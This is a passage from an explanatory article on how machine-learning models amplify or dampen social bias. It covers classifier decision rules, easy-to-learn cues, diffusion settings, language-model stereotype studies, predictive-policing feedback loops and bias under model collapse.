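A model without errors therefore reproduces the gap in the human markers' scores, fair or not, and its measured bias amplification is zero. The measure is also zero for a model that wrongly gives ten weak learners high scores and ten strong ones low scores, because the two kinds of error cancel.

In the earlier hiring example, assessors approved 30 of 100 women and 60 of 100 men. A model that approves 45 of each scores −0.15. The minus sign means only that the gap has shrunk. Whether that is an improvement depends on whether the assessors' decisions were sound, which the measure assumes.

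Wang and Russakovsky found this problem in COMPAS's own risk scores. Amplification between two racial groups was close to zero at almost every cut-off for "high risk". Yet at every realistic cut-off, the groups differed widely in how often the tool rated people who did not reoffend as high-risk. The reoffending labels are also doubtful, since they usually come from arrest records.

*The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) reports a different result on COMPAS data, a 20.58% increase in racial disparity. It tested a newly trained model instead of the tool's own scores, and it compared the groups' rates by dividing one by the other. Dividing and subtracting can give very different results. If a model lowers two groups' rates from 20% and 10% to 15% and 5%, the gap is still ten points, so the directional measure gives zero, but the ratio grows from two to three.

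Some tasks have no correct labels to match, so the amplification score depends on what the outputs are compared with. Wang and Russakovsky had a language model called FitBERT fill in the missing pronoun in sentences about 32 occupations. Its task-to-group amplification was 0.137 compared with an even split between "he" and "she". The same outputs scored 0.037 compared with the pairings in English Wikipedia, part of the model's training data, and −0.125 compared with the actual US workforce of 2016. Which figure matters depends on whether the program is meant to reflect who holds these jobs or to avoid guessing a worker's gender from the job.

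## Why a trained model can be more skewed than its data

An AI system can exaggerate a skew in its data even though training adjusts the model to match that data. This can happen when a program turns the model's probabilities into answers, or when the model learns some cues faster than others. Some reported amplification, however, comes from comparing a model's outputs with the wrong part of its data.

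### Picking the likelier answer

Women were 67% of the people cooking in the imSitu training pictures. Suppose a model has to label the cook as a man or a woman in 100 new pictures with the same mix. In 60 of them the person is clearly visible, and the model is always right. In the other 40 the person is blurred or facing away, so the model can only go by how often cooks were women in the training pictures, and gives "woman" a probability of 67% each time.

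| | Always picks the likelier answer | Picks at random, following its probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Clear pictures labelled "woman" | 40 | 40 |
| Ambiguous pictures labelled "woman" | 40 | 27 |
| All pictures labelled "woman" | 80 | 67 |
| Correct labels | 87 | 82 |

The model's probabilities are well calibrated and the same in both columns, so the extra skew comes entirely from the rule for turning them into labels. That rule is also the more accurate of the two, because a "man" label assigned at random to an ambiguous picture is wrong two times out of three.

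Leino, Black and colleagues (2018), in *Feature-Wise Bias Amplification*, worked out how large this effect is for the most accurate classifier possible. They define bias amplification as the share of cases that receive a label minus the share that should, so their measure concerns the overuse of a label and not groups of people. Suppose the measurements for each of two classes follow a bell curve, and the centres of the curves are D standard deviations apart. If the commoner class makes up a share p of all cases, the best classifier assigns this share to it:

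A trained model can be more skewed than its data even when it makes as few errors as possible. If the features don't clearly separate two classes, the most accurate guess for an ambiguous case is often the more common class, so the model can predict that class more often than it occurs. Suppose a fraction p of cases belongs to class A, and a single feature is normally distributed within each class, with equal spread and means D standard deviations apart. The most accurate classifier then assigns class A to a fraction 1 − (1 − p) × Φ(β + D/2) − p × Φ(β − D/2) of cases, where β = −ln(p / (1 − p)) / D and Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. With p = 0.7 and D = 1, it predicts class A in about 83% of cases, although only 70% belong to it.

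Suppose a classifier picks the likelier of two classes from a single measurement, which follows a bell curve of the same width in each class. If 75% of cases belong to the more common class and the centres of the curves are two standard deviations apart, the classifier assigns 79% of cases to that class. At one standard deviation it assigns 89%, and at half a standard deviation 99%. The less the measurement helps to tell the classes apart, the more the classifier relies on the base rate. If the two classes are equally common, this skew disappears.

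The same pattern appears in real data. In a set of breast cancer records, 63% of cases had the more common label, and a simple classifier with 94% accuracy overused that label by 2 percentage points. In a set of diabetes records, the more common label had a similar share, 66%, but the classifier was only 80% accurate and overused that label by 8 points.

Best guesses can also widen a gap between groups. In the earlier hiring example, assessors approved 30% of the women and 60% of the men. Suppose a model knows only each applicant's sex and a score that averages one standard deviation higher for suitable applicants than for unsuitable ones. By the same formula, the most accurate model approves about 17% of the women and 68% of the men, so the gap grows from 30 percentage points to about 50.

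Leino and colleagues call this kind of amplification unavoidable, in the sense that removing it makes predictions less accurate. In the cooking example, random picks get about five fewer labels right in every hundred. That loss may be acceptable in a program that fills in pronouns, but few patients would want their diagnosis picked at random. A developer can also avoid choosing between amplification and lower accuracy by reporting the probability instead of a single label.

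A setting called temperature controls how a language model chooses its next word. At zero, the model always takes the most probable word, and at higher settings less probable words appear more often. In bias tests run at temperature zero, a slight leaning in the model's probabilities therefore tends to become a firm one in its output.

Forced choices are not the whole explanation, since about a third of the amplification that Jia and colleagues measured remained without them.

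### Cues that are easy to learn

In *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification*, Hall, van der Maaten and colleagues (2022) looked for causes by creating the skew themselves. They used sets of small images, including CIFAR-100, which has photographs of 100 kinds of thing. They labelled a random half of the kinds "yes" and the rest "no", and trained networks to predict the label. They turned some of the images into photographic negatives to create two groups.

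Inversion does not change what a picture shows, so the researchers could control exactly how closely group and label were correlated. In one version, they inverted 20% of the "yes" pictures and 80% of the "no" pictures. Inversion is also easy to detect. A network trained only to detect it was correct on 96% of the CIFAR-100 photographs.

A network that looked only at inversion and always picked the likelier answer would label every ordinary picture "yes" and every inverted one "no", and it would be right 80% of the time. The rate of "yes" would rise from 80% to 100% for ordinary pictures and fall from 20% to zero for inverted ones. The combination of relying on an easy cue and always picking the likelier answer amplifies the bias. If the network instead picked at random according to its probabilities, the rates would stay at 80% and 20%.

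The real networks came closest to this early in training. Their accuracy rose quickly on pictures that fitted the pattern, but started very low and climbed slowly on those that went against it. Amplification was strongest at this stage, fell as the networks learned to recognise the objects, then rose slightly near the end of training.

To check that the easy cue was responsible, Hall and colleagues swapped group and label. The networks now had to predict whether a picture was inverted, and the objects in it determined its group. This time the networks weakened the link between group and label early in training, because they learned to spot inversion before learning anything about the objects.

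A further experiment varied the difficulty gradually by blending two photographs into each picture, for example an aeroplane that determined the label and a bird that determined the group. When the aeroplane was much easier to see, networks dampened the bias. As the bird became more prominent, the dampening weakened and eventually turned into amplification. Amplification therefore seems to arise mainly when a model can recognise the group more easily than the class it has to predict.

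Amplification also depended on how strongly group and label were linked in the data. With no link, there was nothing to amplify. Amplification grew with the strength of the link, until the link was so strong that there was little room left to exaggerate it.

Amplification was high in the smallest networks, fell as the networks grew, and rose again in the largest, but accuracy improved with size throughout. Hall and colleagues suggest that a small network has to rely on whatever is easiest to detect, while a large one can detect both the object and the inversion and uses the inversion to make its predictions more confident. They also varied weight decay, a setting that keeps parameters small. The value that minimized amplification was nearly three times the value that gave the best accuracy, so tuning a model for accuracy alone can produce more amplification than necessary.

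These tasks had only two labels, two groups and tiny pictures. The result may still help explain the findings on photographs of people, where a person's sex is often easier to make out than what they are doing. But developers can seldom change how visible a group is. Even measuring it may require training a model to recognise people's sex or race, which many developers would rather not do.

### Many weak clues and few examples

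A model can overuse a label even when both labels are equally common and no single feature stands out. Leino and colleagues traced this to features that are each only slightly informative. Suppose tiles, jars and tea towels are each slightly more common in pictures of women than of men. Each should get a small weight when the model predicts the person's gender. If training makes all these weights a little too large, the errors add up, and the model predicts "woman" too often.

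The researchers tested the idea on artificial data split evenly between two labels. Each label had one strong feature pointing to it, and one label also had 1,000 weak features pointing to it. They trained a simple classifier by stochastic gradient descent, the usual method of adjusting parameters after every few examples. The classifier assigned the label with the weak features to about 74% of cases instead of 50%.

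In similar tests with 100, 500 and 1,000 training examples, the overuse shrank as the data grew. Some other training methods produced much less overuse from the same kind of data, so the training procedure is part of the cause.

Unlike the effect of best guesses, this one can be removed without losing accuracy. Leino and colleagues kept only the features with the most influence in each direction. A network trained to predict which celebrity faces annotators had labelled "attractive" had used that label 7.7 percentage points too often. The change reduced the excess to 0.2 points, while accuracy went from 79.6% to 79.9%. On a medical dataset called *prostate*, the excess fell from 47 points to 10 and accuracy rose from 53% to 90%. On another, called *colon*, the excess fell only from 23.1 points to 22.6.

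The celebrity result shows how often the network used the label overall, but not whether it applied the extra labels to women or men. It is therefore weaker evidence about bias between groups than the similar vocabulary suggests.

Hall and colleagues found that amplification first rose and then fell as they cut their training set in stages to a tenth of its size. They suspect that with very few examples, networks learn accidental patterns instead of the real skew, and a network can't amplify a skew it hasn't learned. The skew in their data was in one obvious cue, whereas the skew in Leino and colleagues' data was spread over many faint ones. In both studies, though, more data reduced amplification once the training set was of moderate size.

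### One model for several groups

A model can also make more errors about one group than another. In *An Effective Theory of Bias Amplification*, Subramonian, Bell and colleagues (2024) study when sharing a single model widens that gap. They define the expected disparity as the difference between two groups' errors when each group has its own model. The observed disparity is the difference when both groups share one model trained on their combined data. They divide the observed disparity by the expected one and count a ratio above 1 as amplification.

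Suppose separate models have average errors of 10 for one group and 12 for the other, while a shared model has errors of 9 and 15. The gap between the groups grows from 2 to 6, so the ratio of the shared model's gap to the separate models' gap is 3. Because this ratio compares errors, it can exceed 1 even when group and outcome are no more strongly associated in the shared model's outputs than in the data.

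The theory gives formulas for these errors in ridge regression, a method that predicts a number from a weighted sum of features and penalises large weights. The researchers imitate neural networks of different sizes by first passing the features through a layer of fixed random weights and varying the layer's width. The formulas hold in the limit where the numbers of examples, features and parameters all grow in proportion.

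According to the theory, a shared model can amplify the gap even when each group supplies half the data and no feature is misleadingly associated with a label. It's enough that the groups differ in how much their features vary, how noisy their labels are, or how features relate to the right answer. Amplification is especially strong when there are about as many features as examples and far more parameters than either. Making the model larger does not always close the gap.

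The ratio can fall below 1 because the separate models have become so unequal, even if the shared model treats the groups no better than before. This can happen when the separate models have about as many parameters as training examples. A model of that size can only just fit all its examples, noise included, and tends to make very large errors on new cases. If the groups are equal in size, a separate model has half as many examples as the shared one, so it reaches this point with half as many parameters.

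It is uncertain how far the theory applies to real networks, because it assumes a linear model and data that roughly follow bell curves. Linear models often cannot learn even a single unit of an ordinary non-linear network. To apply the theory, a developer would also have to estimate the label noise and the variation in features for each group, which is hardest for a small group.

Its results on training time also differ from those of the inverted-image experiments. In the theory, the ratio starts near 1 and large shared models amplify more as training goes on, whereas Hall's networks amplified most near the start. The two studies measure different things, and Hall's data contained an easy cue to the label, which the theory's equal-sized groups lacked. But together they rule out any simple advice to stop training early or to keep going.

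### Settings in an image generator

A diffusion model makes a picture by starting from random noise and removing it step by step. In *How I Met Your Bias*, Roos, Iakovleva and colleagues (2026) showed that changing only the settings for this process in trained models, leaving their parameters unchanged, could raise or lower bias.

One setting, the guidance scale, controls how closely the picture follows the request. At each step the program predicts once with the request and once without it, then exaggerates the difference. This pulls pictures towards a typical example of the request, much as a best guess favours the more common answer. The researchers trained models on handwritten digits whose background colour usually matched the digit. With weak guidance and few steps, the colours matched less often than in the training data, and with strong guidance, more often.

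The number of steps also affected the skew by itself. In a version with all ten digits, 90% of the training pictures had the matching colour. The share among generated pictures was below 90% with few steps and above it with many. The researchers then asked Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator, for "A portrait photo of a lawyer". As the number of steps increased, the share of men rose from 94.9% to 98.7%, so the share of women fell to about a quarter of its earlier level. A score for picture quality levelled off early, while the skew kept growing.

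Roos and colleagues suspect that using few steps introduces numerical errors, which push some pictures away from the usual result. They had expected extra random noise during generation to have a similar effect, but it made the digits more skewed. They reason that most paths from noise to picture lead to the common kind, so a random jump is more likely to land on one of those paths than to leave one.

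The lawyer result shows that the bias changed, but it can't show amplification because the researchers had no comparable figure for lawyers in the training data. They also tested a collection of faces in which age was linked with gender, but their paper gives the skew of that collection as 95% in one place and 99.5% in another. The digits are therefore the clearest evidence that one trained model can both amplify and reduce a bias. A bias figure for an image generator means little without the settings used to generate the images.

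### Comparing prompts with captions

Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023) looked for a comparable figure for the training data in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*. They compared Stable Diffusion's pictures of people in 62 occupations with the public collection of captioned images it had learned from. For each occupation, they measured how far women's share was from 50% in the generated pictures and subtracted the corresponding distance for the training pictures. Women were 25% of engineers in the training pictures and 10% in the generated ones, so the amplification was 40 − 25 = 15 percentage points.

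The average over all occupations was 12.57 points when the researchers used any training picture whose caption mentioned the occupation. But about 60% of these captions specified gender, while a typical prompt, such as "A photo of the face of an engineer", did not.

People also mention gender more often when it is unusual for the job. Captions specified gender for 68% of the female mechanics and 30% of the male ones. Among engineers, women were 40% of those whose captions specified gender and 10% of those whose captions didn't. A prompt without a gender word resembles the captions without one, and women were also 10% of the engineers the model generated from such prompts.

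The captions differed from the prompts in other ways. For example, many captions about presidents described the head of a company or a sports team, while the generator tended to draw leaders of countries. Seshadri and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with captions closer to the prompts.

| Training pictures used for the comparison | Average amplification (percentage points) |
|---|---|
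| Any caption that mentions the occupation | 12.57 |
| Captions without gender words | 8.66 |
| Captions most similar to the prompts | 6.76 |
| Most similar captions, without gender words | 4.35 |

Finally, they used the training captions as prompts, and amplification fell to 0.68 points. That test is rather easy, because many of the captions specified a gender, and the generator drew the specified gender 98% of the time. For captions that left gender open, amplification was 2.05 points, which is a fairer estimate of how much the model exaggerates the skew in its data when prompted with text like its training captions.

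About two-thirds of the apparent amplification thus came from the comparison. The remainder averaged 4.35 points but ranged from 1.11 for prompts beginning "A photo of the face of" to 8.72 for those beginning "A portrait photo of". For two of the four prompts, the average was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Some of the remainder could come from the part of the system that processes the prompt, a version of CLIP trained on private data that the researchers could not examine.

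The people who reported amplification were right about what users see. Someone who asks for an engineer, with no further detail, gets a higher share of men than appears in the training collection's pictures of engineers. But this happens largely because short prompts resemble an especially skewed part of the collection. Seshadri and colleagues therefore suggest that rewriting captions to read more like users' requests might help more than changing the model.

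### Whether language models exaggerate human bias

In a commentary of July 2026, Marin-Llobet, Lehr and Banaji (2026), in *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions*, argue that language models are amplifiers of human bias and not just mirrors of it. They write that biases in models' outputs are typically exaggerated relative to "the training data and the humans who produced it", and that many biases grow with each new generation of models. (Lehr owns shares in a company that works on removing bias from machine learning, though the commentary states that it is not expected to profit from the publication.)

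Most of the studies they cite for exaggeration support only half of that comparison. Two use psychological tests to compare a model's answers with those of human participants. Another, as Roos and colleagues point out, compares image generators' pictures with real-world statistics, which cannot show whether a model amplified a skew in its training data or copied it.

A fourth, *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (2024), had models complete sentences such as "A person who says [text] tends to be", with the text in either African American English or Standard American English. Other prompts named the person's race. According to the commentary, the dialect prompts brought out stereotypes more negative than anything people today willingly say. But training text includes things people wrote long ago or anonymously, so a model could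 produce worse stereotypes than people now admit to without being more skewed than its data.

The claim about successive generations rests on five studies, three of which show how mixed the evidence is. *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tested eight models from 2023 and 2024. In one task, a model received two names, such as Julia and Ben, and a list of words, such as "wedding" and "office", and had to write one of the names after each word. Scores could range from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no bias, and larger models generally scored higher. In one run with "black" and "white" instead of names, GPT-4 wrote "white" after all eight pleasant words and "black" after all eight unpleasant ones.

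Bai and colleagues also asked the models to make decisions, such as which of two candidates should apply for an executive job and which for a secretarial one. The models made biased decisions on 19 of 21 stereotypes, but this bias was weaker and had no apparent relationship with model size. Decisions are closer to what matters when people use the models, so this result counts against the commentary's claim. And neither task compares one generation of models with the next, because a large model can be older than a small one.

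*Explicit vs. Implicit* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025; a different Zhao from the 2017 image study) tested whether models agreed with stereotypes when asked directly, and whether their choices followed those stereotypes. In the choice test, a model was given two contrasting words, such as one for career and one for family, and a shuffled list with five names for each of two groups. It had to pick a name to go with each word, and the answer counted as stereotyped only if both choices fitted the stereotype. Among the Llama models before post-training, larger models agreed with the stereotype less often, down to 3% of tests, but made stereotyped choices more often, up to about 72%.

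This is better evidence of a trend. Averaged over six stereotypes, the share of stereotyped choices was 60% for GPT-4 Turbo and 75% for its successor GPT-4o. However, the scoring may inflate the trend. A model that picked two different names at random would score 28% (5/10 × 5/9), while one that randomly picked one name from each group would score 50%. Part of a rise with size could therefore come from larger models picking one name from each group more often because the two words form a contrast. That would not explain scores well above 50%, such as GPT-4o's 97% on gender and occupation. But the tests ran at temperature zero, so a slight preference that held across prompts would score as high as a strong one.

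Wu and colleagues had models hire members of invented peoples and found that, in every model family, newer and larger models sorted groups into jobs more than their predecessors did. The sorting index for Claude Sonnet 4 was more than eight times that for Claude 3 Haiku, which was at about the level of random hiring. Raising the temperature to 1.5 made no significant difference for three of the four models tested, so forced choices probably do not explain this result. An older model may spread jobs evenly because it makes less use of the feedback, so a low score does not prove that a model is fair. Wu and colleagues also note that newer and larger models do better on standard tests of bias.

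The evidence therefore supports a narrower claim than the commentary makes. On some indirect tests, larger or newer models were more biased than smaller or older ones, but on direct questions they were usually less biased. Hardly any of this work measures the training data, which outsiders can't do for private models. These three studies tested models from 2025 or earlier, so they can't show whether the trend continued in 2026 models.

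Marin-Llobet and colleagues' argument that cleaner data would not be enough is stronger, and the hiring game with invented peoples supports it. Their other example of a bias from outside the data is weaker. Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *AI–AI bias*, found that language models chose items with a pitch written by a language model more often than people did. This shows that the models' preferences differ from people's, but the preference could still come from the training data.

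### When models dampen bias

A model can also weaken a skew, most directly when it fails to recognise which group an example belongs to. In the most extreme version of the inverted-image experiment, every "yes" picture was ordinary and every "no" picture was inverted, so a network could fully reproduce the skew only by recognising inversion perfectly. The networks sometimes failed to recognise it in the CIFAR-100 photographs, so their outputs were slightly less skewed than the data.

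Training one model on two groups can help the group with less accurate labels. Subramonian and colleagues coloured handwritten digits red or green at random and trained networks to tell the digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9. They gave 5% of the red digits and 25% of the green ones the wrong label. When each colour had its own network, the one for green digits did much worse. A single network for both colours had similar error rates on each, because what it learned about shapes from the more accurately labelled red digits also applied to the green ones. This depends on the same rule being right for both groups, as it was for the red and green digits.

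Post-training can also reduce bias. For *Generative language models exhibit social identity biases* (2024), Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues had 77 language models complete sentences that began with phrases such as "We are". Nearly all the base models described "we" positively and outsiders negatively, but only some of the post-trained models did.

How skewed a model appears may depend on the test. When Zhao and colleagues trained two small Llama models on human preferences for harmless answers, the models almost stopped agreeing with stereotypes, but they still matched names to words in stereotyped ways about as often as before. This training rewards acceptable answers, and matching two names to two words may not resemble answering a question about prejudice.

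## What happens when a model's outputs become new data

A model can exaggerate a skew even when it learns from a fixed dataset. Once people use the model, its outputs can also change the data that later models learn from, a cycle researchers call a feedback loop. The outputs must change the data, and the changed data must then change the next model. Most studies that follow both steps are simulations, while most evidence from real use covers only one.

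### Patrols that follow the records

Predictive policing software uses records of past crime to forecast where crime will happen next. PredPol, the best-known American product, uses a method adapted from earthquake research. Each recorded crime raises the forecast for the same small area, as an earthquake raises the chance of aftershocks, and the effect fades over time. Police then patrol the areas with the highest forecasts, and any crimes they record there can enter the next forecast.

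In *To predict and serve?*, Lum and Isaac (2016) ran PredPol's published algorithm on police records of drug crime in Oakland, California. According to a summary by the American Mathematical Society, the resulting patrols would have targeted Black people about twice as often as white people, although estimated drug use was similar in both groups. This disparity came from the police records, and when Lum and Isaac also assumed that extra patrols would lead to extra arrests, the algorithm repeatedly selected the same neighbourhoods for patrols.

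Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, explain the loop with an urn of coloured balls. They imagine a city with one officer and two districts, A and B. Suppose both districts have the same amount of crime, but the police hold six records from A and four from B. The urn starts with six red balls for A and four black ones for B, and every day has two steps:

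1. The police draw a ball at random and put it back. Red sends the officer to A, and black to B.
2. If the officer finds a crime there, the police add another ball of that colour.

Assume that every visit turns up one crime. On the first day, the officer has a 60% chance of going to A. If that happens, A has 7 of the 11 records, and the chance of a return visit rises to 64%. Otherwise A has 6 of the 11, and the chance falls to 55%. On average, the chance for the second day is

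(0.6 × 7/11) + (0.4 × 6/11) = 0.6,

exactly what it was at the start. The same is true of every later day. The officer records nothing in the district left unvisited, so no amount of patrolling reveals that the two districts are alike.

In any one city, the share of patrols that go to A eventually settles at a value that depends on chance. Ensign and colleagues show that this value follows a beta distribution whose two parameters are the starting numbers of records.

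| Starting records in A and B | Average long-run share of patrols in A | Range that covers 95% of cities |
|---|---|---|
| 6 and 4 | 60% | 30% to 86% |
| 60 and 40 | 60% | 50% to 69% |
| 600 and 400 | 60% | 57% to 63% |

The right share is 50% in every row. A city that starts with ten records may end up near 50% by luck, but a city that starts with a thousand almost never will. When crime is equal, the loop on average preserves the original skew rather than enlarging it.

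The loop exaggerates real differences in crime rates. If a visit turns up a crime 10% of the time in A and 11% of the time in B, the urn model eventually sends every patrol to B, although B's share would be only 52% if patrols were proportional to crime rates. This can take an extremely long time. B's records grow roughly in proportion to A's raised to the power 1.1 (11% divided by 10%). If A and B start with equal records, A's would have to multiply by 9¹⁰, or about 3.5 billion, before B had 90% of the total.

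The process is much faster when old records expire, because recent patrols then count for more. Ensign and colleagues simulated 1,000 days using figures from two Oakland districts, giving each record a 1% chance of expiring each day. Based on estimated drug use, 56.7% of patrols should have gone to the district with more records, but the simulated share approached 100%.

### Correcting for where the officers went

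Ensign and colleagues propose a correction that discards some of the records. When an officer finds a crime in one district, the software keeps the record with a probability equal to the other district's share of patrols. Suppose 90% of patrols go to A, and every visit to either district turns up one crime. The chance that a given day adds a record is then

for A: 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09

for B: 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09.

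New records now arrive equally from both districts and gradually dilute the old skew. If crime rates differ, they arrive in proportion to crime. However, the method discards 82% of the records in this example. A related statistical method keeps them all but gives less weight to those from heavily patrolled districts.

In simulations, the correction brought both the urn and PredPol close to the right shares, although PredPol's forecasts remained noisy. The correction works on the records alone, so a police force could use it without access to the software's code. But it assumes that officers find crime at the rate it happens. If officers search people more readily in one district, the corrected records will still overstate crime there.

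### How well the urn fits real policing

The main objection is that police also learn about crime from the public. Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler (2018), in *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*, point out that most such systems rely on crimes that victims report, such as burglary and car theft. The Markup (2021) describes this research as the work of PredPol's founders. PredPol told Mic that it did not forecast drug crime, because police can enforce drug laws selectively.

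Crime reports from the public weaken the feedback loop. If these reports and officers' discoveries count equally, Ensign and colleagues' formula gives the busier Oakland district about 60% of patrols, close to the correct 56.7%. But their simulations of PredPol itself still seemed prone to runaway feedback, even with many reported crimes in the data.

In the Human Rights Data Analysis Group's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, Lum replied that the Oakland data were a version of the police department's crime reports. This only partly answers the objection. Drug offences seldom have a victim who calls the police, so reports of them probably depend more on patrols than reports of burglary do.

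Reports from the public also depend on policing. Isaac (2018), in *Human in the Loop*, cites research finding that Americans reported only 40% of nonlethal violent crimes and 32% of property crimes. Across 26 large cities, having 10% more police officers per head was associated with about 1.5% more reporting of household thefts. Distrust reduces reporting. After police officers in Milwaukee beat a man named Frank Jude, minority neighbourhoods made an estimated 22,200 fewer emergency calls.

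Brantingham and colleagues studied a real deployment. Between November 2011 and January 2013, officers in three divisions of the Los Angeles police received daily maps with 20 small target areas. On each of 510 days, the map came from either an algorithm or a police analyst, chosen at random, and the officers did not know which. The shares of Black, Latino and white people among those arrested did not differ significantly between algorithm days and analyst days. Arrests inside the target areas were about twice as high on algorithm days, but so was crime, and arrests per crime were similar or lower.

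This is good evidence that the algorithm did not make arrests more skewed than analysts' maps did. The researchers acknowledge that it does not show that either kind of patrol was fair. The study also could not easily detect a feedback loop, because the two kinds of map alternated on the same streets and any skew that built up in the crime records could have influenced both. The researchers warn that the result may not hold for systems that use arrest data or focus on offences where officers have more discretion.

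Real records show part of this loop for such offences. Isaac describes how New York's police changed their enforcement of the law against possessing marijuana in public. Arrests rose from 1,851 in 1994 to 39,212 in 2003, and the highest proportion were in mainly Black and Latino neighbourhoods. Marijuana use is very unlikely to have grown 21-fold, so the records mostly reflected police activity. A forecast based on them would have sent officers back to the same places.

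### Models that label their successors' data

Model output already appears in the places where developers collect data. *Data Feedback Loops* (Taori and Hashimoto, 2022) recounts that Google researchers began to watermark machine translations because they feared their own system would train on them. *Fairness Feedback Loops* (Wyllie, Shumailov and Papernot, 2024) mentions that unrealistic AI images of baby peacocks crowded out photographs of real ones in search results.

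Taori and Hashimoto worked out when the resulting bias stays within limits. In their set-up, people label m new examples in each round and the current model labels k more. Developers add both to all the earlier data and train a new model. Let δ be the most that one round of training can shift the bias away from that of its training data, and let D be the total drift from the original human labels. After many rounds, the model has labelled a share k/(m + k) of the data. If the drift has settled, then

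D = [k/(m + k)] × D + δ,

which gives

D = [(m + k)/m] × δ.

They prove that the drift never exceeds this amount. The limit is 2δ if the model supplies half the new labels and 5δ if it supplies 80%. So bias can stay bounded forever, as long as people keep adding their own labels and each model stays close to its data.

The size of δ made a large difference in their experiments. In a collection of small images, half of them showing dogs, the share that the model labeled as dogs rose by only 0.8 percentage points over 90 rounds when the model supplied 80% of new labels. Accuracy improved over those rounds because the dataset grew tenfold.

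On imSitu, the collection with the cooking pictures, the researchers looked at activities where women were about 70% of the people in the data. The first model predicted women 90% of the time, so δ was about 20 points and the formula gave no useful limit. After 16 rounds, the share of women was 97% when 80% of the labels came from the model, and 95% when half did. In activities skewed towards men, the share of men also rose. Most of the increase for women came from the first model, and the loop added another five to seven points.

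The way a model picks its answers also affects δ, as it does within a single training run. Taori and Hashimoto had a small language model complete sentences for 13 rounds and counted the quotation marks in each completion, a sign of repetitive text. When the model sampled words roughly according to their probabilities, the average rose from 0.4 to 0.6. When it searched for the most likely sentence, the average rose from 2.5 to 5.7, above the limit they had estimated.

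Drift can also be in a direction that most people would welcome. The program that searched for likely sentences produced less toxic text over time, with the toxic share of its outputs falling from 14.5% to 11.5%. Since 23% of the human text was toxic, the loop moved the outputs further from the data.

The formula assumes a fixed group of users. Wyllie and colleagues also consider users who leave because a system serves them badly, which means later datasets contain fewer people like them. This can create a gap in coverage even if no model output enters the data.

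Wyllie and colleagues simulated chains of models, each trained on labels or pictures produced by the one before it. In one experiment with CelebA, a dataset of celebrity faces, accuracy dropped by 15% and the minority group disappeared from the data completely. Fairness could deteriorate even when the original dataset was unbiased. The researchers reduced the damage by choosing each batch of training examples to represent every combination of group and label. This method requires knowing which group each person belongs to, and it cannot bring back a group that has already vanished.

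### How rare cases disappear

*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) examines what happens when generative models are trained on the output of earlier ones. In model collapse, each generation departs further from the distribution of the original data, and rare cases disappear first.

This can happen even to a model that copies its data's frequencies perfectly. Suppose a dataset has 1,000 examples, one of which is of a rare kind. The model generates 1,000 new examples to train its successor, each with a 0.1% chance of being of that kind. The chance that none of them is equals

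0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 37%.

If the kind is absent, neither the successor nor any later model in the chain has examples to learn it from. The kind has about an 84% chance of disappearing within ten generations. A common kind, with 300 examples out of 1,000, would almost certainly survive. Sampling therefore keeps the average skew steady but loses coverage, so the missing mass grows with each generation.

### Keeping the original data

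In this example, each generation's output replaces the earlier data. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) argue in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* that developers are more likely to add new data to old. They found that models trained on a growing mixture of real and synthetic data did not collapse.

A model that learns a single number shows why this helps. Suppose it estimates the average height of a population from 1,000 measurements, then generates 1,000 heights around its estimate for the next model. If each dataset replaces the last, every generation adds as much expected squared error as the first, so the tenth model has ten times the first one's error. If the datasets accumulate, the newest one makes up half of the second model's data, a third of the third model's, and so on. The total error is then

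1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + …

times the first model's error, and this sum never exceeds about 1.64.

The error stops growing, but it stays above what the real measurements alone would give. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) reports the same disadvantage in research on accumulating data, where the large volume of synthetic examples leaves the final model worse than one trained only on real data. It also describes an alternative, combining the real data with output from only the newest model, which avoids collapse if the synthetic share is small. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) cites research in which regularly adding new real data also prevented collapse.

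Bias can grow even when collapse is prevented. Taori and Hashimoto kept all their original data and added human labels in every round, yet predictions for activities associated with women still became almost entirely female. Keeping old data while adding new data stops random errors from building up, but each new model can still increase an existing skew.

Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026), in *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, tested bias and collapse together. They trained a small language model on 27,752 human-written biographies from 28 professions. The model then wrote a new version of each biography from its first 30 tokens (word fragments) and was trained on the results. The researchers repeated this for five rounds, discarding the earlier synthetic text each time. After each round, the model had to choose the right profession for real biographies from two options, and they measured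 the gap between its success on men's biographies and on women's.

| Round | Gap score | General knowledge test |
|---|---|---|
| Human text only | 13.2 | 42.1% |
| 1 | 15.8 | 42.0% |
| 3 | 15.9 | 35.5% |
| 5 | 19.4 | 32.1% |

Proskurina and colleagues conclude that fairness deteriorates before the usual signs of collapse appear. The first round fits this, since the gap grew while general knowledge hardly changed. The third round fits less well, because by then the knowledge score had fallen by more than six points and the gap had barely moved since round one. The model did get steadily better at predicting its training text. But that text was its predecessor's output, which had probably become more predictable, so better prediction was not a good measure of the model's quality.

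A second version of the experiment shows that the gap score can be misleading when a model is failing. The model wrote whole biographies after reading three real ones. The gap rose to 18.8 in the second round and was back to 13.5 by the fifth, but this drop was not an improvement in fairness. By then the knowledge score was 24.6%, about the same as guessing among four answers, and the model picked the right profession less often than before.

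The gap also grew when the researchers trained a fresh copy of the original model in each round, reaching 17.9 and 18.9 in the two versions, while general knowledge declined less. This suggests that the synthetic text itself carries much of the bias. But the model had only half a billion parameters, and the researchers gave no margins of error, so the effect in large commercial models could be quite different.

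### Pictures and descriptions passed between models

Model output can shift the mix of people in a dataset without any retraining. In *Investigating Associational Biases in Inter-Model Communication of Large Generative Models* (January 2026), Dogan, Weiss and colleagues connected a model that describes pictures to one that draws them. They started with photographs of people showing an emotion or doing an activity. The first model described the emotion or activity in at most 60 words, and Stable Diffusion drew a new picture from the description.

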